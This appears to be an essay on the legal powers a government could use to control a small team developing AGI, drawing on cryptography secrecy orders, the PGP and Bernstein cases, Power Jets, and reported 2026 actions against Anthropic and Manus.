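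In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to defense agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried security markings when they arrived, and the other 43 covered applications without markings.

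Inventors can't easily predict an order, because the lists are secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that the last readable American list dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators. The government released a 2009 version with almost everything except the headings blacked out.

A secrecy order forbids the inventor and anyone else who knows about the invention from revealing it. Deliberate disclosure can bring two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the patent. An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely, and it stays in force even if the inventor abandons the application.

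The inventor can ask the agency for compensation once the Patent Office has found the invention patentable, and can sue if the offer is too low. The committee called this right "more illusory than real". The military had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders since 1940, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945 and had denied ten of them. Defense agencies paid nothing for an invention they didn't use if only the government would have bought it. An inventor with other possible customers had to prove what the invention was worth without being able to show it to them. In 1956, for example, David Pelton Moore received a secrecy order while he was trying to interest the United Mine Workers in a new explosive. The order lasted only a year, but Moore said it ended the union's interest.

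### The orders on Davida and Nicolai

In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university's Milwaukee campus. In April 1978, Davida, one of his graduate students and the foundation received a secrecy order, requested by the NSA, that allowed them to discuss the device only with federal agents. The order included no information about what the danger was, how long the secrecy would last or how to appeal.

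Davida could hardly have obeyed the order. He first heard about it in a telephone call, while several students who were waiting to see him listened. The department secretary might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. The government wanted the names of everyone who had received the report, and Davida worried that he might have to prove he hadn't leaked it himself.

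His chancellor protested, newspapers picked up the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, later told Congress that the order had been a well-meant attempt to hold a line that researchers had already crossed.

At about the same time as Davida, three Seattle inventors, Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, received a secrecy order on a cheap scrambler for keeping telephone and radio conversations private. Inman made this decision himself. His staff disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he chose to "err on the side of national security", according to an internal history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

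The inventors told their story to the journal *Science*, and Senator Warren Magnuson asked the government to give them a hearing. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the NSA announced, without ever asking for the inventors' side, that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived". The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978. The inventors got their patent in 1980, and Inman remarked that the NSA had given the inventors excellent advertising.

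No judge reviewed either order. Publicity was the main reason both were lifted, and inventors can't rely on it if their cases are too dull or too technical for a newspaper. The NSA became more careful afterwards. It required a board of senior employees to approve each request, and by 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

### Inventors who never apply for a patent

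The government still uses the Act. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, reports that 6,543 orders were in force and that 18 of the new ones in fiscal 2025 were on private inventors. Officials call these "John Doe" orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, lists 76 John Doe orders among the 674 new orders of the previous five years. The figures don't show how many John Doe orders from earlier years are still in force. The NSA requested only two of the 674, so cryptography now seems to be a very small part of the system.

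The Act's largest gap is that the government reviews an invention only if somebody applies for a patent on it. The NSA's director said that if Davida had published in a journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." Nestor points out that a 2013 change to patent law widened the gap by making it safer for inventors to publish first and apply within a year.

Inventors can also keep an invention to themselves instead of applying for a patent. In 1937 a board of the US Army's Signal Corps decided that two code machines designed by its cryptologist William Friedman were too important for even a secret patent application. The team of five could likewise keep a new learning method secret. A patent would eventually show competitors how the method worked, and the team might never find out who was using it.

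Even if the team did apply, a secrecy order would be a poor way to stop an AGI project. The Act punishes people for disclosing an invention, so the team could apparently keep using its method to train a model in private. The order would keep the method from other developers, which matters if the government fears its spread, but the team would still have the AGI.

### Asking researchers to submit their papers

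In 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, giving only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He warned that some of the papers might break arms export law, because the government classed codes as munitions and publishing them could count as export. The institute held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would defend them in court if necessary, but the government took no action. Inman later said that Meyer had acted on his own.

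In a 1978 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they required private researchers to get permission before publishing cryptographic ideas. American courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and are especially suspicious of it, because it lets officials silence people before they speak. The department thought a narrower system of review, with precise rules and proper safeguards, might be acceptable. Inman disagreed with the opinion, which remained unpublished until Congress put it on the record in 1980.

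The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In 1977 two of its officials suggested to the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American academic research, that the NSA controlled all work on cryptography. The House committee found no law that gave the NSA such control. The foundation let the NSA comment on grant proposals but kept the right to fund them. In 1980 the NSA objected that publishing results from proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA code, could seriously harm national security. Both men eventually got their grants.

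A group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators then worked out a compromise with the NSA's chief lawyer. Researchers would send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency could suggest changes or delays. Researchers could ignore the suggestions or decline to take part. Davida, the only member of the group to vote against the plan, feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

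By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found security problems in two, and their authors agreed to solutions for both. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough, might be published despite the NSA's review because the journal was reviewing it at the same time.

This system worked because the field was tiny. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also employed people who understood every paper. AI has tens of thousands of relevant researchers, by Scher's estimate, and one conference, NeurIPS, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. AI models could now do much of the reading, but they would have to recognize the one paper that mattered, and a small team that wanted to keep its method secret wouldn't submit it.

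### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Academics had mostly won the freedom to publish by the mid-1980s, but software was still subject to export controls. In *RIP George Davida, veteran of the original crypto wars*, Patti (2026), who published cryptographic software himself, credits Davida with protecting research and Phil Zimmermann with protecting software distribution.

In 1991 Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email so well that governments would struggle to read it. He gave it away, and friends put it on computer bulletin boards and the internet. Copies soon reached other countries, though nobody had applied for the export licence that strong encryption software needed as a munition.

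In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann over the export of his encryption program, PGP. Zimmermann said he hadn't exported it himself, and it was legally unclear whether putting free software on an American computer that foreigners could reach counted as an export. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why, so no court ruled on what he had done.

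By then a conviction couldn't have taken PGP out of circulation. People around the world had copies, and programmers outside the United States were improving it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave the program to Americans from its website, and its press had printed the source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book. The export rules didn't apply to printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned such a book, turned it back into a working program and gave the program to anyone who wanted it.

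### Bernstein and the status of source code as speech

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish a short encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition under the export rules and needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The government soon conceded that he could publish the paper but maintained that the program was still restricted because a computer could run it.

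Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Later that year she held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Clinton administration moved most encryption software from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, and in 1997 she ruled against those too.

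In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with her, two to one. The majority noted that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, and that officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason without court review. It emphasized that it was not treating all software as speech.

This ruling is no longer binding, though people often cite it as settling that code is speech. The appeals court withdrew it in September 1999 so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. They never decided it, because in January 2000 the government changed the rules to let people publish encryption source code online if they notified officials. Bernstein challenged the remaining restrictions, and the district court dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it wouldn't enforce them against him. Patel's decisions are still useful to lawyers,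 but other courts don't have to follow them.

Other rulings give weaker protection. In 2000 the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but it didn't strike down the export rules. In 2001 the appeals court in New York agreed that code is speech, but upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for copying DVDs. The judges reasoned that the government was regulating what the program did rather than the ideas in it, so the government had an easier test to pass. The Supreme Court has never decided how far a government can restrict the publication of code.

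Business interests probably mattered as much as the lawsuits. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually had to export a weaker version. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser, using spare time on his institute's computers. Foreign companies could sell products with stronger encryption, and American firms complained that the export rules lost them customers without keeping strong encryption from anyone. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption to protect their customers.

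The controls had some effect while they lasted, since millions of people abroad used American software with weak encryption through the 1990s. They constrained Netscape, which had products, customers and lawyers, but did little to stop Zimmermann and his friends.

### Model weights and unpublished methods

American courts would probably protect a paper about a new learning method more strongly than a file of weights. Other cryptographers could read Bernstein's program to learn how his idea worked. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, although researchers do study them, so a judge might see the file mainly as a machine. If courts followed the DVD ruling, the government could ban publishing dangerous weights by showing that it had a substantial reason and wasn't suppressing much more speech than necessary.

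The government would need evidence of an exceptional danger to stop a paper from being published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, under a law that makes nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it. The government dropped that case when a newspaper published similar information. No comparable law covers AI. In 1980 a Justice Department lawyer told Congress that, without a statute or an extraordinary danger, the government "may have no remedy at all" against someone who has no agreement with it.

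An AGI that could kill many people would surely be an extraordinary danger, but officials would have to convince a judge quickly that a project posed such a danger, perhaps with only a short piece of code as evidence. The inventors might have little legal opportunity to respond. Nestor describes a case in which the inventors of a defense against heat-seeking missiles challenged a secrecy order as a violation of free speech. The court refused to hear that argument because the government had already lifted the order, so the harm was in the past. If inventors sue while an order is still in force, the evidence may be a state secret.

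Free speech protections would be of little use to a team that didn't want to publish. An order to stop a training run or hand over a server would mainly raise questions about property and whether any law authorized the order.

The AI industry might also be less hostile to controls than the software companies of the 1990s were. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep the weights of their best models secret, so a ban on publishing weights would barely affect them and would hurt competitors who give models away. A secret team would have no customers to speak up for it, though Nicolai's group had none either and still got a senator's support.

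Free copying is as much of a problem for AI as it was for PGP, even though weights are much bigger than a program. Printing a model with 594 billion weights would take well over 100 million pages, so nobody could smuggle it out as a book. But the whole AGI that Byrnes imagines would take up at most about 100 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second could send in a little over two hours. Whoever received a very large model would still need a server full of AI chips to run it, which gives governments a second chance to act. They would not have that chance with Byrnes's AGI if it ran on a gaming PC. A method is easier to copy than any weights. If it could be explained in 30 pages, as Greenblatt estimates for the core idea of language models, its inventors could memorize it.

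The NSA's most basic problem was that it usually got involved only after research had been published. A government that found the team of five before they had told anyone about their work would be in a better position. Only a few people might know the method, and officials could offer them money, jobs or a contract with a secrecy clause.

But other people can make the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, worked out essentially the same encryption method that Rivest, Adleman and Adi Shamir invented independently and published four years later. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997. By then anyone with a computer could use the method, because Zimmermann had built it into PGP.

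## Government interventions in AI companies in 2026

The NSA had little power over private cryptographers, because they could do their work and publish it without the agency's help. AI companies, by contrast, need customers, licences and investors. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments used those needs to control developers they already knew about. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models, and China reversed the sale of a startup that had already moved abroad. Neither government took ownership of a developer in these cases.

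### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. That fall the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

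The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military computer systems. He said it might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

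At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Some agencies cut off Claude within hours.

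The formal decision came on 3 March. Its only justification was a four-page memo, dated 2 March, that called Anthropic a hostile party. On 4 March, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under one of the laws on 26 March, and the case then also went to the regional appeals court, according to a brief Anthropic (2026) filed in the other lawsuit. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on almost every point. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, but the undisputed evidence showed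 that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Lin also doubted that officials truly feared sabotage, because a few days before the designation they had threatened to force the company to keep supplying them.

In the other lawsuit, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon, two to one.

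Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the two courts could disagree. The appeals court accepted Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but it was applying a 2018 law that, in the majority's view, doesn't require one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malice.

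The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin had already found Hegseth's ban on all dealings with the company illegal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has overturned rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

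All of this pressure worked by threatening Anthropic's sales. Anthropic told Lin that the measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A team of five that sells nothing could ignore a supply-chain designation, but it would find a lawsuit much harder. Anthropic's supporters in the Washington case included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

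### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it now needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models, even a foreign employee in its American offices. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the warning apparently came from Amazon. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other models. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

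The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials send such letters fairly often to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

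The order's legal basis was doubtful. One of the two provisions that the department cited concerns military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, so it doesn't clearly justify barring Canadian civilians. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software normally isn't one. The remote access bill that the House had passed in January suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power. By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

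Two weeks after the first letter, the department exempted some trusted organizations and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the rule on Mythos. It then withdrew the controls altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that officials had evaluated the risk of the models falling into the wrong hands, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers got Fable back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

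Transformer called the order arbitrary because officials had no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. That is a fair criticism, but the order was also the fastest intervention of the year, and it took only one letter, without a judge's involvement. It worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, has foreign customers and obeys the law. The same letter might change nothing for the team of five if they used their model only among themselves.

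### Voluntary review before release

On 2 June, ten days before that letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review system. According to HSF Kramer (2026), developers can let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before release, mainly for hacking abilities and other threats to national security. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* cites a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

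Large companies may not feel free to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organizations that the government had vetted. Stratfor reports that the administration pressured OpenAI to do this, and that OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI had good reason to cooperate after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The administration reportedly finished the detailed rules in early August but declined to publish them. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

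Under the scheme, as Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes it, security agencies build a classified test of what a model can do, and developers may ask whether their unreleased model qualifies. A model trained on eight chips could qualify as easily as one trained on 100,000, which is an advantage over the American state laws, since those depend on training compute and revenue. But a small team would have to come forward voluntarily, and because the test is secret, it couldn't find out on its own whether the government would be interested in its model.

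Some small teams might still volunteer. Just Security notes that companies often join voluntary schemes for selfish reasons, and a team with a valuable model might want help protecting it from foreign spies, or an official review to show investors.

### China's reversal of the Manus sale

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as research. Its founders started the company in Beijing and moved it to Singapore in July 2025 (Fortune, 2026). On 29 December Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. Chinese officials said almost immediately that they would review the deal, because Manus still relied on Chinese staff and technology.

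In March 2026 China barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of the company and told both sides to withdraw. The announcement was one line long, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026).

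Separating the companies took another four months. In June, Meta cut off Manus's staff from its internal data, and The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors were preparing to buy the company back for $2 billion. In August, Manus told users that some of the data they had created since Meta's purchase had to be deleted, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that Manus announced on 1 September that it was formally independent again, with its founders still in charge.

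Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) reports that founders and investors bought Manus back from Meta, and that in October its parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital.

Manus was legally based in Singapore and its buyer, Meta, was American, yet both obeyed the Chinese government. The exit ban on Manus's founders was probably a major reason. Meta also had a reason to avoid a conflict, because it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

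China has since made it harder for such people to leave. According to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel since earlier in 2026. By September the government had begun telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips.

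Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September. China can bar people who harm national security while abroad from leaving again for six months to three years, according to CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect*. ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) adds that officials can stop people from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, and in some cases don't have to tell them. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), the immigration authorities deny that the rules affect ordinary travelers.

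Travel limits are better suited to controlling small projects than any measure the United States used in 2026, because they apply to the people who know the method rather than to chips or sales. But officials have to identify people before restricting their travel, and those restricted so far are prominent. An exit ban also doesn't stop anyone from working inside the country or make them share the results.

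The US government's power to restrict travel is weaker. In 1981 the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's agents abroad. Agee had announced his campaign publicly. If a researcher had said nothing, officials would have to show that he or she was likely to cause serious damage overseas before revoking the passport.

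### Powers that could reach a team of five

Suppose an informant tells the FBI that five Americans with eight H100s in a rented office are close to building an AGI. They bought the chips legally with their savings, and they have no customers. No federal agency has general power to license or stop AI development, so officials would have to use a law written for something else.

| Power | Legal basis | What officials need first | Speed | Likely court dispute |
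| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search warrant | Fourth Amendment and the rules of criminal procedure | Good reason to expect evidence of a crime | Hours | Whether the evidence was good enough, and when the team gets its property back |
| Export-control letter | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A risk that the technology reaches a dangerous foreign user | A day | Whether the Act covers AI models; free speech, if the letter prevents publication |
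| Defense Production Act | The Act, passed in 1950 | A national defense need | Days or weeks | Whether the team must supply something it doesn't sell |
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | An emergency with a foreign cause, and a foreign interest in the property | Days | Whether there is a foreign interest |
| Review of foreign investment | A section of the Defense Production Act | A foreign investor | Three to four months | Whether the government showed the investor its evidence |
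| Compulsory purchase | A specific act of Congress, with compensation under the Fifth Amendment | A law that covers this property | Months, if Congress has to act | The price, for years |
| Contract or job offer | Ordinary spending and hiring powers | The team's consent | Days or months | Hardly any |

(A secrecy order would apply only if the team sought a patent.)

### Search warrants

A judge can approve a search warrant within hours, and agents could then copy every file in the office. But a warrant requires a suspected crime, and building an AGI isn't a crime. The most likely suspicion is theft of trade secrets, since people capable of building an AGI may well have worked for a large AI company. In January 2024 FBI agents searched the home of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who had secretly founded an AI startup in China. Two months later prosecutors charged him with stealing files about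 the computers that Google uses for AI. A former employer's complaint could give the FBI a similar reason to search the team's office. Suspected hacking, fraud or illegal exports would also be grounds for a search.

If officials only feared what the team might build, a careful judge should refuse their request. The government may also have to pay damages for a mistaken seizure. In 1990 the Secret Service, while investigating hackers, took computers from Steve Jackson Games, a small Texas publisher that was not under suspicion, and kept some of them for months. A federal judge later awarded the company about $50,000 in damages, partly because the agents had seized material it was preparing to publish.

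A warrant also lets the state seize evidence, but it doesn't give the state control of the project. If no charges follow, the team can ask a court to return its server, and nothing forbids the team from continuing its work the next day.

### Export-control letters

The Commerce Department could send the team a letter like the one it sent Anthropic on the same day it heard about the project. Deliberately violating export controls can bring 20 years in prison. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies, so to challenge the order in court, the team would have to argue that the department had gone beyond what Congress allowed, as Anthropic's customer did, or that the order was unconstitutional.

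But the letter would only restrict transfers of the model to foreigners, so the five could continue training if they were all American. If one were Canadian, the other four might have to exclude their colleague from the project, which could cripple it. An order that also stopped them from publishing their method would raise the same free-speech objections as the cryptography cases.

### The Defense Production Act and the steel mills

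Hegseth's other threat was to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. This was at least a plausible way to get Claude, because Anthropic was already selling it. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject such an order for something it doesn't normally supply. The team of five doesn't supply anything, so it would have a good argument for refusing.

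A less famous part of the Act is more promising because it lets officials demand reports and inspect records and premises without suspecting a crime. They must need the information to carry out the Act, for example to assess the defense industry. President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on this power. A person who deliberately refuses can go to prison for up to a year. The team might argue that Congress wanted to count factories, not search for secret inventions, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

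The original Act also let the president requisition property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court decided *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the most important case on government seizures.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep production going. He did not rely on a statute, because the government considered the requisition procedure too "cumbersome" for the crisis. A district judge ruled against him within three weeks, and the Supreme Court did the same on 2 June, by six votes to three. The Court held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, and that Truman had none. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when he acts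 against the will of Congress, which had rejected a general power to seize factories in labor disputes.

If a president simply ordered agents to take the team's server, the team's best defense would be *Youngstown*. The case protects companies less well against other kinds of pressure. Anthropic cited it in challenging Trump's order that agencies stop using the company's products, and this was the only claim Judge Lin rejected entirely. She held that Anthropic hadn't shown that Trump had clearly exceeded the president's own constitutional authority. Telling agencies which software to use is much closer to a president's ordinary job than taking somebody's property.

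The steel strike also threatened only a shortage of steel. If officials could show that an AGI was about to cause a catastrophe that would kill millions of people, judges might give the president much more freedom than Truman got. The Washington court's reluctance to interfere in April suggests how cautious judges can be in wartime. Winning in court would also help the team less than it helped the steel companies, which got their mills back in as good a condition as before. A court can order the government to return a server and delete its copies, but officials would still know what they had learned from them.

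### Powers that need a foreign connection

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president freeze property within days after declaring an emergency. The threat has to come largely from abroad, and some foreign person or country must have an interest in the property. The government usually can't keep what it freezes, because the Act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack by foreigners. The Act also makes an exception for the exchange of information, and federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

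The United States has a review like the Chinese one that undid the Manus sale. A committee of officials examines foreign investments in American companies, and the president can prohibit an investment or reverse it years later. Courts can't review the president's decision, but they can require a fair procedure. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond.

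Neither power covers a team of five Americans living on their savings. If the team had taken money from a foreign fund, the committee could force the fund out, but a full review takes longer than the ten weeks eight H100s might need to train the AGI that Byrnes imagines. If the fund were forced out, the team would need a new investor, and the founders of Manus had little trouble finding one.

### Compulsory purchase

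The government can take private property for public use if a law authorizes it and the owner gets fair compensation. One law already lets it use any patented invention without permission, after which the inventor can sue for payment, but that law doesn't cover a secret learning method, which has no patent. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government would probably have to pay for the method if it found a lawful way to take it. A surviving provision of the 1948 military draft law lets the president take over a plant that refuses an order for the armed forces, but Congress wrote it for factories that make goods. Congress would most likely have to pass a new law to let the government take over an office with a server.

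Congress can do that in days if it is frightened enough, though the debate would also alert the team. A lawsuit over the price wouldn't have to delay the takeover, because a court can settle the amount afterwards, though that could take years. Eight H100s cost about $320,000, but courts usually ask what a willing buyer would have paid, and investors have put about $8 billion into SSI before it has sold anything. The team could ask for far more than that if its AGI worked, while the government might answer that a machine too dangerous to sell has no market value.

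### A contract or a job

The government can make an offer without a crime, a foreign investor or an act of Congress. An offer is also the safest way to keep the method secret, because an inventor who has signed a secrecy agreement is much easier to silence than one who has signed nothing. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval, and gave the government his profits.

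But the government may be too slow. It took 18 months to give Anthropic the clearance it needed for classified work, nearly as long as Byrnes's longest estimate of the time from the first impressive result to superintelligence. A company could offer more money sooner, as Meta did when it tried to buy SSI. Some researchers would also insist on limits to what the government may do with their work. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over two such limits, so a team that knew about it might not trust a contract to protect those limits.

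Officials would be tempted to make the offer and threaten the alternatives in the same meeting, as Hegseth did. This might well work on a team of five, since few people without lawyers would risk finding out whether the FBI was bluffing. But if the team sued, the threats could help its case. Hegseth was willing to call Anthropic either indispensable or dangerous, whichever would get a signature, and Lin treated this as evidence that Hegseth didn't believe the company was dangerous.

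## What a government holds after a takeover

In 1944 Britain used an offer and a threat to take over Power Jets, much as Hegseth tried to do with Anthropic. The small company had built the engine of the first British jet plane and worked in a factory the government had paid for. According to Hansard (1944), the official record of Parliament's debates, Sir Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, told the directors that he needed the factory back for a national research center, and that the company could either sell itself to him or stand idle until the end of the war. The directors sold, and within two years the engine's inventor and most of his leading engineers had resigned.

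### How Britain bought Power Jets

Frank Whittle, an officer in the Royal Air Force, patented a jet engine in 1930. The Air Ministry's experts thought it impracticable, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he could hardly afford the £5 renewal fee. A year later he and two former air force pilots founded Power Jets with an investment bank, which put in £2,000 at first. Their engine ran in April 1937, eight months before the company hired its first full-time employee. The timeline *Power Jets a brief resumé* lists 25 staff in January 1940 and 144 a year later. In May 1941 a plane with a Power Jets engine flew for 17 minutes.

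The company depended on the state well before the takeover. A £5,000 ministry contract kept it alive in 1938, but the work now came under the Official Secrets Act, which made it harder to attract private investors. From mid-1939 the government covered all the company's expenses and paid it a fixed profit. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords that private investors had put in about £20,000 and the government more than £1 million. The factory had cost the government about £350,000.

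The ministry also gave the contracts to produce the engines to larger companies, first Rover and later Rolls-Royce, and passed Whittle's designs on to them. Whittle thought this was unfair to the people who had risked their money on him. In April 1943 he proposed that the government nationalize the whole jet industry and offered to give up his own shares, but Cripps nationalized only Power Jets.

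Cripps told the directors that the Treasury would pay no more than £100,000. The ministry refused their request for arbitration, and they reluctantly accepted a little more. Grace's Guide, a history of British industry, puts the final price at £135,563 10s. Whittle's two co-founders received almost £46,800 each, and people who had invested cash or services got back about three times what they put in. Whittle got nothing from the sale because he had already given his shares to the state. The government awarded him £10,000 soon afterwards, and a royal commission raised the award to £100,000 in 1948.

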